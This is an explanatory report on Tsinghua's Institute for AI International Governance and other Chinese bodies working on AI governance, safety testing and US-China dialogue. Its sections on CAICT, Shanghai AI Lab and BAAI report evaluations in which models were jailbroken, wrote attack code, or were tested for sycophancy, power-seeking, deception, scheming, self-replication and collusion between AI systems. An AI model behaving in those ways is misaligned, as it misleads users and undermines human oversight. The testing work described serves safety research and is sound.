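# Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Its Chinese Peers

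## What is I-AIIG, and what does it do in Chinese AI governance?

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It studies how governments and international bodies can govern artificial intelligence, and organizes meetings on the subject for Chinese and foreign experts. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, Tsinghua approved the institute in April 2020. Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, is its dean. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs its academic committee. The institute's stated purposes are to increase Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership, and to give intellectual support to China's part in global AI governance.

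I-AIIG influences Chinese AI governance through research, meetings and its dean's advisory posts. It cannot write binding rules or penalize companies, and other Chinese bodies test AI models.

### Terms and neighbours

Much of the foreign interest in I-AIIG comes from people looking for Chinese equivalents of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study, test or help reduce risks from advanced AI. The United States and Britain set up theirs in late 2023. These institutes focus mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

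*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a report from October 2024, reviewed open sources for government-linked Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes. It divided that work into three areas: technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. I-AIIG qualified only in international cooperation, because its research concerns policy. The industry ministry's think tank and a state-backed laboratory in Beijing qualified in all three. The comparison is two years old, but nothing in I-AIIG's 2026 programme would change the result.

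Six other Chinese actors work on the same questions:

- The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a university center, also at Tsinghua, for security research and unofficial diplomacy.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a state-backed laboratory that builds and evaluates AI models and hosts a large annual conference.
- Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that builds models and does technical safety research and testing.
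- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also evaluates AI products.
- The AI ethics researchers of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, of whom Zeng Yi is the best known, work at its Institute of Automation (CASIA).
- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise for AI safety and governance, outside the state research system.

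Tsinghua and four of these institutions were among the eight founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Some of the contact between these bodies and foreigners is track 2 dialogue, which means unofficial talks between experts from different countries that are meant to inform official talks. Participants can try out an idea without committing their governments to it. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the outcome of the fifth session, a statement on cyber and biological misuse in which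 the signatories ask for stronger safeguards on frontier models and better capacity to evaluate them.

Mandarin has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so when a Chinese institute announces work on AI *anquan*, the word alone does not show what kind of work it is. An English speaker may take "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents or loss of control, and "AI security" to mean protection against attackers. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can cover both, along with political control of what a chatbot writes. One 2024 technical standard has "security" in its official English title and "safety" in the title of an American translation. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also warns that Chinese policymakers often seem to use "controllable" to mean national control over AI, not the technical safety of a system.

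### Who runs the institute

Xue came to AI from public administration. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, and he now also heads Schwarzman College, according to I-AIIG's *XUE Lan*. He chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance and holds a non-resident fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

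I-AIIG lists two vice deans under him. Liang Zheng presents much of the institute's research. Xiao Qian, a former diplomat who served in the Chinese embassies in Russia and Britain, is also deputy director of CISS, according to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*. A management committee sits above the deans. Yang Bin, a senior Tsinghua official, headed it in December 2026, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, was honorary president in October 2024, but the institute's current list of leaders does not include that post.

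I-AIIG's international academic committee includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who is prominent in debates about the dangers of advanced AI. He often speaks at the institute's events.

### Research

I-AIIG's researchers write mostly about rules and institutions. Their earlier papers covered China's policies on algorithms, the lessons of the European Union's AI Act for China, and the motives behind American policy towards Chinese AI. Some of their work concerns the growth of China's AI industry, so I-AIIG is not a safety organization in the narrow sense. Other studies look at AI inside government. One paper featured on I-AIIG's home page found that citizens contact officials less when an AI system answers them, and that systems that learn from data discourage them more than those that follow fixed rules.

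A speech Xue gave at Tsinghua, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), is fairly representative of the institute's thinking. Xue argued that better models do not bring social benefits by themselves. His main example was the car, which was a status symbol for a few rich people for a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype. Cars spread after Ford cut the price and after roads, filling stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights had developed around them. Xue suggested that today's language models may be like the engines of that early period. AI still lacks much of its equivalent of roads and traffic law, such as settled rules on who owns data, who is liable when a medical system errs, and who audits and certifies a product. He also recalled a visit to California, where officials told his group that self-driving trucks were technically ready for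 long highway routes but that they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were opposed. On this view, regulation helps make wide use of AI possible. That is a convenient position for a government that wants both rapid adoption and control, though the history of the car gives it some support.

The institute's most ambitious recent product is the World AI Capacity Index, which covers 92 countries and which Xue presented as a consultation draft in July 2026. The draft defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. The institute says earlier comparisons judged AI development and AI governance separately, whereas the index combines them in one model. The development side covers the creation of knowledge, the spread of technology and the resulting value, and the governance side covers strategy,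 regulatory capacity and the ability to learn and adapt. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) gives as the main finding that development is running ahead of governance in many countries, and that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread.

The index measures countries rather than individual AI systems. A high score would suggest that a state is well equipped to use and regulate AI, but would not show whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. The text is a draft for comment, so its method and results may still change.

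### Forums and UN partnerships

I-AIIG's other main activity is bringing experts together. Its largest regular event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which it organizes every year with partner universities. Speakers in 2023 included Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and a session on frontier AI safety had participants from the American developer Anthropic. The November 2025 forum was held at the University of Melbourne, with nearly 100 experts from six countries. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) reports that Russell warned there of accidents "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl" if companies keep deploying systems they do not understand. The latest edition took place on 2 December 2026 at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which hosted it jointly with Tsinghua and the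 National University of Singapore. Experts in law, public policy and education joined those in AI. The forums cover frontier safety among many other subjects, which in 2026 ranged from the global order to AI literacy and the welfare of children.

I-AIIG also holds a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the government-backed event in Shanghai each July. The 2026 forum, on 18 July, was its fourth there and drew more than 300 people. Huawei co-organized it, according to I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), and the China offices of the UN Development Programme and UNICEF supported it. Besides the index, the forum featured a rating programme for AI safety in cars. The International AI Governance Association and a vehicle-testing company of the China Merchants group launched the programme, and I-AIIG only hosted the launch.

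I-AIIG's ties to the UN have become closer in 2026. In April, United Nations University (2026) announced a hub on ethical and responsible AI, which I-AIIG hosts on the Tsinghua campus. Liang Zheng coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of the UN university's institute in Macau. The hub's work covers joint studies of AI risk monitoring and ethical evaluation, training for policymakers, and a planned dual master's degree. The hub was also listed as a separate organizer of the July forum in Shanghai, which makes the partnership look a little broader than it was, because I-AIIG hosts the hub and one of its own vice deans helps run it.

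On 6 July, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance co-hosted an official side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states. I-AIIG (2026) reports that Xue objected there to excluding researchers by nationality and proposed "safe zones", fields such as AI safety where scientists would keep working together regardless of relations between their governments. Two days later, the institute gathered more than 40 officials, scholars and company representatives behind closed doors to discuss frontier AI, including whether current methods of evaluating models are good enough, according to I-AIIG (2026). In September it took part in a session in New York during the UN General Assembly. These events give I-AIIG an audience of diplomats and UN staff, but no formal say in UN decisions.

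### The Capitol Hill panel

Xue's most visible appearance of the year was on a panel about the existential risks of AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). Xue and Zeng Yi took part by video link, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other panelists were the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger.

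Sanders asked Xue whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue answered that it had not done so effectively. He said the AI summits, UN mechanisms and many regional initiatives were fragmented, and he blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than technology, and rivalry between the major AI countries. He said the idea of a race between the United States and China was inaccurate because a disruptive innovation elsewhere could upset the whole field. He said the two countries could work together on safety standards and on "protocols for emergencies", in the wording of I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), and could help poorer countries get access to AI.

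The invitation drew criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, and *The Washington Post* attacked Sanders's approach in an editorial. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The panel was not binding, but it put a Chinese government adviser's account of Chinese AI policy before an American political audience, and few Chinese institutions have someone who can do that.

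### How a university institute can matter

In China, ministries and other state agencies write the binding rules on AI. Zeng told the panel that ten ministries had recently issued joint measures on AI services that imitate human companions, including limits on how these services may deal with children. Scholars have no part in enforcing such rules, but they can influence them earlier, while officials are still working out what the problem is and what other countries have done about it.

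Part of this work is advising the government. Xue was a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2024, according to Beijing Normal University's *Speakers 2024*. Scholars also draft principles and propose laws. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue described Chinese AI governance as learning by doing. The expert committee on which he and Zeng worked first wrote general principles. Laws on personal information and data security followed, and then regulations for particular technologies, such as the interim measures on generative AI. Chinese law professors have gone further and proposed a complete AI law, which would require safety assessments for "critical AI", but it is not a government bill.

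I-AIIG also passes ideas between China and the rest of the world. Its study of the EU's AI Act drew lessons for Chinese regulators, and until September 2023 it published a newsletter summarizing foreign think-tank reports. Xue explains Chinese practice abroad as "agile governance", in which regulators act early with imperfect rules and revise them later, work with companies to find risks, and keep heavy penalties for clear dangers to the public.

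Xue also defends official policy. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization outside the UN system with 29 founding countries, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports. In an interview that month with the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue rejected the suspicion that the new body was meant to replace the UN and praised Xi Jinping's foresight. He also named loss of control as the most concerning risk from AI and insisted that humans must keep ultimate control over it. Any reading of I-AIIG's positions has to account for both the warnings he gives in Washington about AI and his defense of government policy at home.

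It is hard to establish how much of this ends up in the rules. Xue's account shows that scholars were involved early, but not that any ministry took its wording from them. Xue, not the institute, also holds the advisory posts, so some of the influence attributed to I-AIIG may be his own.

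## How does I-AIIG share advice and diplomacy with Tsinghua's security center and the Chinese Academy of Sciences?

It is also hard to separate a person's influence from an institute's with CISS, I-AIIG's closest peer, because Xiao Qian helps lead both. Fu Ying used to link them too, as chair of CISS in its early years and later as I-AIIG's honorary president. Da Wei was the director of CISS in November 2025, according to CISS (2025), which leaves Xiao as the clearest current link between the two leaderships.

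CISS and I-AIIG have overlapping staff but different mandates. CISS opened on 7 November 2018 as a think tank for international security and strategy, and AI is only one of its subjects. In the autumn of 2026, its home page carried articles on Russia's parliamentary election, weapons in space, and trade between China and Europe. Its work on AI mostly examines how the technology could start or worsen a conflict between states, above all between China and the United States. I-AIIG works only on AI, and much of its diplomacy goes through the UN. Xiao seems to keep the two jobs apart, since she signs her essays on relations with Washington as deputy director of CISS.

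### The CISS-Brookings dialogue

CISS's main work on AI is a track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution. Xiao described its origins in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), the transcript of a webinar. After a security forum at Tsinghua held a session on AI in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu about holding regular talks. Fu and John Allen, a retired US general who then headed Brookings, started the project, and the first round took place that October. Tsinghua approved I-AIIG six months later, so the dialogue was never an I-AIIG project.

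Chris Meserole, who helped set it up on the American side, told the same webinar that the organizers were worried about an arms race. AI had just beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and each government could see the other investing in military uses of AI while the two hardly talked. Meserole also hoped that norms on military AI might spread as nuclear norms had, beginning between two rivals and then reaching other countries.

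The teams meet about twice a year, usually in a third country. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, explain that the two think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. Because there were few real cases of military AI to discuss, the teams invented scenarios about autonomous weapons, AI in space or the deep ocean, and commanders who use large language models to help with battlefield decisions.

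Vocabulary turned out to be a problem, so a working group spent part of the project defining terms. By April 2024 the two sides had agreed on 25 terms, and they published a glossary that August. They still disagreed about where autonomy ends and intelligence begins. That disagreement matters for arms control because a limit on "autonomous" weapons does little if each side defines the word differently.

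The dialogue had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The early rounds dealt mostly with weapons, but the 13th, in Dubai in November 2025, worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. More than 40 people attended the 14th, in Munich in February 2026. They discussed what "loss of control" means, how to prevent it, and how terrorists or other non-state groups might misuse AI (CISS, 2026). I-AIIG also works on frontier safety questions like these, so the two institutes' subjects overlap more than they did in 2020.

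In early 2025, Xiao thought the dialogue had met its first aim of opening a channel and building some understanding among the experts, but she said tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

The dialogue's best claim to have influenced governments concerns nuclear weapons. The participants agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch them, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, said at the webinar that the group was proud of this, but he did not say that the presidents got the idea from the dialogue.

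There is some reason to doubt that the talks led to the outcome in Lima. *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a January 2024 essay by two Tsinghua researchers translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States had included human control of nuclear launches in a February 2023 declaration on military AI and removed it from the revised version. Washington therefore already knew the idea. The essay also predicted that the leading AI powers would probably not agree on arms control in this area soon. One of its authors, Zhu Rongsheng, was a fellow at CISS, so at least one scholar close to the dialogue did not expect the Lima outcome. The talks may still have helped by showing each government that the other side's experts could accept the principle.

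### The official US-China talks

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the track 2 dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. CISS and Brookings had been meeting for more than four years by then, but a working unofficial channel evidently did not ensure that the governments arrived with the same agenda.

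Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina. They took about four months to begin. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This made AI a subject for trade negotiators, whereas the CISS-Brookings teams consist mainly of specialists in security and AI.

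Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced a broader agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

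The incident channel looks a lot like one CISS had proposed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in May, three weeks before the Washington agreement, Xiao (2026) called for such a mechanism and suggested that the relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points. She argued that a false warning or an unintended cyber action by a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. The other government might have little time to tell the difference, so an accident could lead to retaliation.

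The evidence that Beijing took up Xiao's idea is weak. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September as an American proposal. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, had also recommended incident reporting in May, so the idea was already common among Chinese experts. Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not published a clear agenda and was leaving the United States to shape much of the discussion. The proposal could also have reached Washington through the American participants in the track 2 dialogue, though nothing public confirms this.

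The expected agenda for November raises a similar question. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists among the likely subjects the classification of AI risks by type and severity, and rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly. This closely resembles the last two rounds between CISS and Brookings, which focused on risk tiers and loss of control. But the account had interviewed core participants in the track 2 talks, so some of the resemblance may come from them. It had also spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, so the agenda is more than a guess.

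Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear principle of 2024. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, had suggested extending that principle to other strategic weapons and argued that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. He wanted the two countries to examine each step of a nuclear decision and agree on where AI must not be used. The Shenzhen understanding has no such detail, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

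It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue planned for November took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

R. David Edelman, an American participant in the track 2 dialogue for seven years, claims only a modest role for it. He told Hass that such talks can explore ideas governments remain free to disown, and that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. His assessment seems about right. CISS sends reports to the Chinese government, but there is no public account of what officials do with them.

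I-AIIG is involved mainly through Xiao, although its leaders and those of CISS also recommend similar things. Xue's "safe zones" for scientific cooperation resemble the "safe venues" that Xiao asked for in September, where Chinese and American researchers could disagree openly without harming their careers or their chances to travel. The two institutes also co-hosted a workshop in July 2026. Because Xiao helps lead both, it is often impossible to say which institute an idea came from.

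### Zeng Yi and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the country's main state organization for research in the natural sciences. Its main voice in AI governance is Zeng Yi, a computer scientist and professor at its Institute of Automation (CASIA) who works on both brain-inspired AI and ethics. In 2019 he helped write the Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI issued with universities, research institutes and companies. Under the principles, developers should serve humanity and control risks.

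Zeng has also argued that outside control will not be enough for systems much more capable than people, and that researchers should try to give AI something like empathy for humans. I-AIIG's policy scholars can't determine whether that is possible, because it is a question for AI research.

Zeng's international work has gone mainly through UN expert bodies. He was in the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which member states adopted in 2021. In July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI and said that humans must keep the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons. This was more than a year before the Lima agreement, which is another reason not to credit that agreement to any one channel.

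From 2023 to 2024 Zeng also sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The body's final report recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum I-AIIG now uses, grew out of that recommendation, so Zeng had a small part in creating it.

At home, Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which works on technical safety as well as policy. Despite its similar abbreviation, it is a city-level body, unlike the national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It gives Zeng no authority over companies elsewhere in China, but it does give him an organization outside the Academy devoted to AI safety, much as I-AIIG gives Xue one for AI policy.

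### The national expert committee

In 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology set up the national expert committee on AI governance, where Xue and Zeng have worked together. That June, the committee published eight general principles, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility. It followed them in September 2021 with a more detailed text, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*.

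The norms address people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Their strongest passage states that people should be free to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with an AI system at any time, and shut the system down, and that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese officials and scholars have repeated that last phrase ever since. Xi used nearly the same words at WAIC in July 2026, as Xiao noted in September.

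The norms carry no penalties and do not explain how a developer could prove that people can still control a system, so a company could endorse them all without changing a product. They are useful because they give ministries an agreed starting point. In 2023 the science ministry and other government bodies issued binding measures on the ethical review of research, which cover some kinds of AI. The norms plausibly laid the groundwork for these measures, but this is an inference from the order of events.

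The committee's present importance is hard to judge. I-AIIG's profile of Xue still lists him as chair, so the committee appears to still exist, but its best-known texts date from 2019 and 2021. Ministries have since written much more specific rules, and general principles are needed less than when China had almost no law on AI.

The committee has given Xue and Zeng more direct access to Chinese rule-makers than the CISS-Brookings dialogue could, because a ministry created the committee and published its work. CISS has better access to American security experts. Its reports reach both governments, but those governments can ignore them without anyone noticing. I-AIIG benefits from the committee through Xue and from the dialogue through Xiao, though it controls neither.

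The tie to CASIA is also the weaker of the two. Xue and Zeng share a committee and both spoke on Sanders's panel, but neither fact shows that their institutes do joint research. The institutes have separate indexes of national AI governance, a subject on which they might have been expected to work together. Zeng's group at CASIA launched its index in 2024, starting with 14 countries, and I-AIIG presented a draft of its own two years later, covering 92.

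## Who tests AI models and drafts technical rules, and what does I-AIIG add?

Neither of these indexes involves testing individual AI models. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Concordia AI test models, but I-AIIG does not.

The 2024 study *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also recommended a topic for foreign safety institutes to raise with each Chinese body. These bodies included TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which drafts AI safety standards.

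| Institution | Technical research and evaluations | Standards | International cooperation | Recommended subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technical research and evaluations, international cooperation |
| BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | International cooperation |
| TC260 | No | Yes | No | Standards |
| I-AIIG | No | No | Yes | International cooperation |

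BAAI had done technical work on safety, but the study described its international meetings as probably more important and therefore recommended BAAI and I-AIIG for the same purpose. Concordia AI is missing because the study focused on bodies linked to the government.

### CAICT's safety benchmark

CAICT has evaluated other organizations' AI systems since 2018 and launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. In the first round, it put 7,343 questions to eight models and gave each model separate scores for responsibility and safety. Some of the tests checked for signs that a model would ask for rights or power, or show hostility to humanity. That July, Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI research institute, told a forum in Shanghai that the benchmark covered red lines in AI development as well as social ethics, according to Concordia AI (2024).

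The next published rounds were narrower. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. In the results CAICT reported for 2025, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%.

CAICT's most worrying results came in July 2025, from a test of 15 open-source coding models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When the testers used advanced tricks to get around a model's safeguards, the models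 refused less than 40% of the time. On its four-grade scale, CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Those models are now well over a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but CAICT had evidently examined this danger in some depth.

In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark. It added a category for frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for sectors such as energy and finance, and for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of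 the risks in the new version, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

The third-quarter round, published in November, measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of facts or principles. The 26 models were sycophantic 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5%, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). The average is a little misleading because hardly any model was close to it. Fourteen were above 10% and eleven were below 5%.

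CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so people choosing between models usually can't see which ones did badly. Companies register for the tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), and they can use a good score in their marketing. Anonymity probably makes them more willing to take part, but it also means that CAICT's work does little to make up for how few safety results the companies publish themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that a reader could match to the model, and only nine had one by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

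Another body under CAICT's ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a benchmark covering 31 safety risks. The centre argued that current frameworks do not meet the country's needs, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. CAICT's benchmark is the best established in China, but the ministry evidently has not settled on it.

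### CAICT and Xue on loss of control

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that proposed prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. CAICT rates data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rates loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as medium-low because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. For that risk, it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

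Xue called loss of control the most concerning AI risk in his *People's Daily* interview, and he had already co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. His position is closer to CAICT's than it looks, because CAICT was advising on where to put effort now, and the most worrying risk may not be the most urgent. Still, a regulator who followed CAICT's ranking would spend more on chatbot data leaks than on keeping advanced AI under control, and Xue would probably object to that.

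CAICT's position may also be changing, since it added loss of control to the benchmark less than three months after the report came out. The report observed that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. It did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed those dangers in public.

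The documented ties between CAICT and I-AIIG are shared events and memberships, not joint research. Wei and Xue both spoke at the 2024 forum in Shanghai, and both are among the leaders of CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

### Shanghai AI Lab and the standards committee

Shanghai AI Lab has a stronger technical record on frontier risks. Its evaluation platform, OpenCompass, is widely used, and its SALAD-Bench test checks, among other things, whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In 2025 it wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI. The framework covers seven kinds of risk:

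- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or release. When researchers applied the framework in 2025, they found recent models in the green and yellow zones and none past a red line. The framework is more useful to a company than a general principle such as "humans must keep control" because it connects a test result to a decision. But it is voluntary,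 so a developer could ignore a red result.

The lab also helped create PACEbench, a test of hacking ability that uses networks of several computers with real defenses. Seven models could exploit some simple flaws but did much worse on the larger networks, and none got past a real firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. It would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to the models of late 2026, but the test is still useful for tracking how quickly models improve.

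The lab's influence on technical rules grew in March 2026, when TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The published list of leaders includes no one from I-AIIG. Concordia AI reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results.

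The committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, grading AI applications by risk, services that imitate human companions, and a way to assess how mature an organization's AI security is. Much can change while a standard is being drafted. An early draft of TC260's 2024 standard on generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that when the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft left those risks out. Working group members can argue over such a passage. Xue can raise the same concern with officials, but he has no visible role in the drafting.

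Tsinghua's policy scholars and the standards committee, TC260, have produced similar work on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that maps the risks of agents by what they do, such as perceiving and planning. At I-AIIG's July forum, Zhu Xufeng, the dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, launched an Agent Safety Governance Framework, which classifies threats and proposes policy responses. I-AIIG gives no sign that TC260 was involved. TC260 can turn its analysis into national standards, while Tsinghua's scholars can only try to persuade others to act on their framework.

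Shanghai AI Lab and I-AIIG both took part in a more technical event, the closed-door dialogue on frontier AI in July 2026, which CnAISDA organized and I-AIIG co-hosted. Xu Jia of the lab presented a model for judging how mature an organization's safety capabilities are, and Xue spoke in the same session about assessing countries' AI capability. I-AIIG does not describe any joint project with the lab. I-AIIG's larger forum that day also had a speaker from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the lab despite the similar name.

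### BAAI

BAAI tests models on FlagEval, a platform that includes some safety evaluations. Some of its senior figures, including Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have warned about extreme risks from AI. Its annual conference had a safety forum in 2023 and 2024, with Chinese scientists and foreign guests such as Stuart Russell and the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. BAAI also co-hosted the Beijing session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists discussed catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control.

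In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations. The listing does not prohibit conversations about safety, but it gives American institutions a reason to be careful and probably makes BAAI harder to work with than when the 2024 study recommended it as a partner.

BAAI's ties to I-AIIG are weak. Russell has spoken at both institutes' conferences, but that is not evidence that they cooperate. Tsinghua and BAAI are both founding members of CnAISDA.

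### Concordia AI

Concordia AI has the clearest working relationships with the others, perhaps because it is small and not backed by a ministry. It wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab. In March 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in frontier AI safety, including model evaluations, security controls and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

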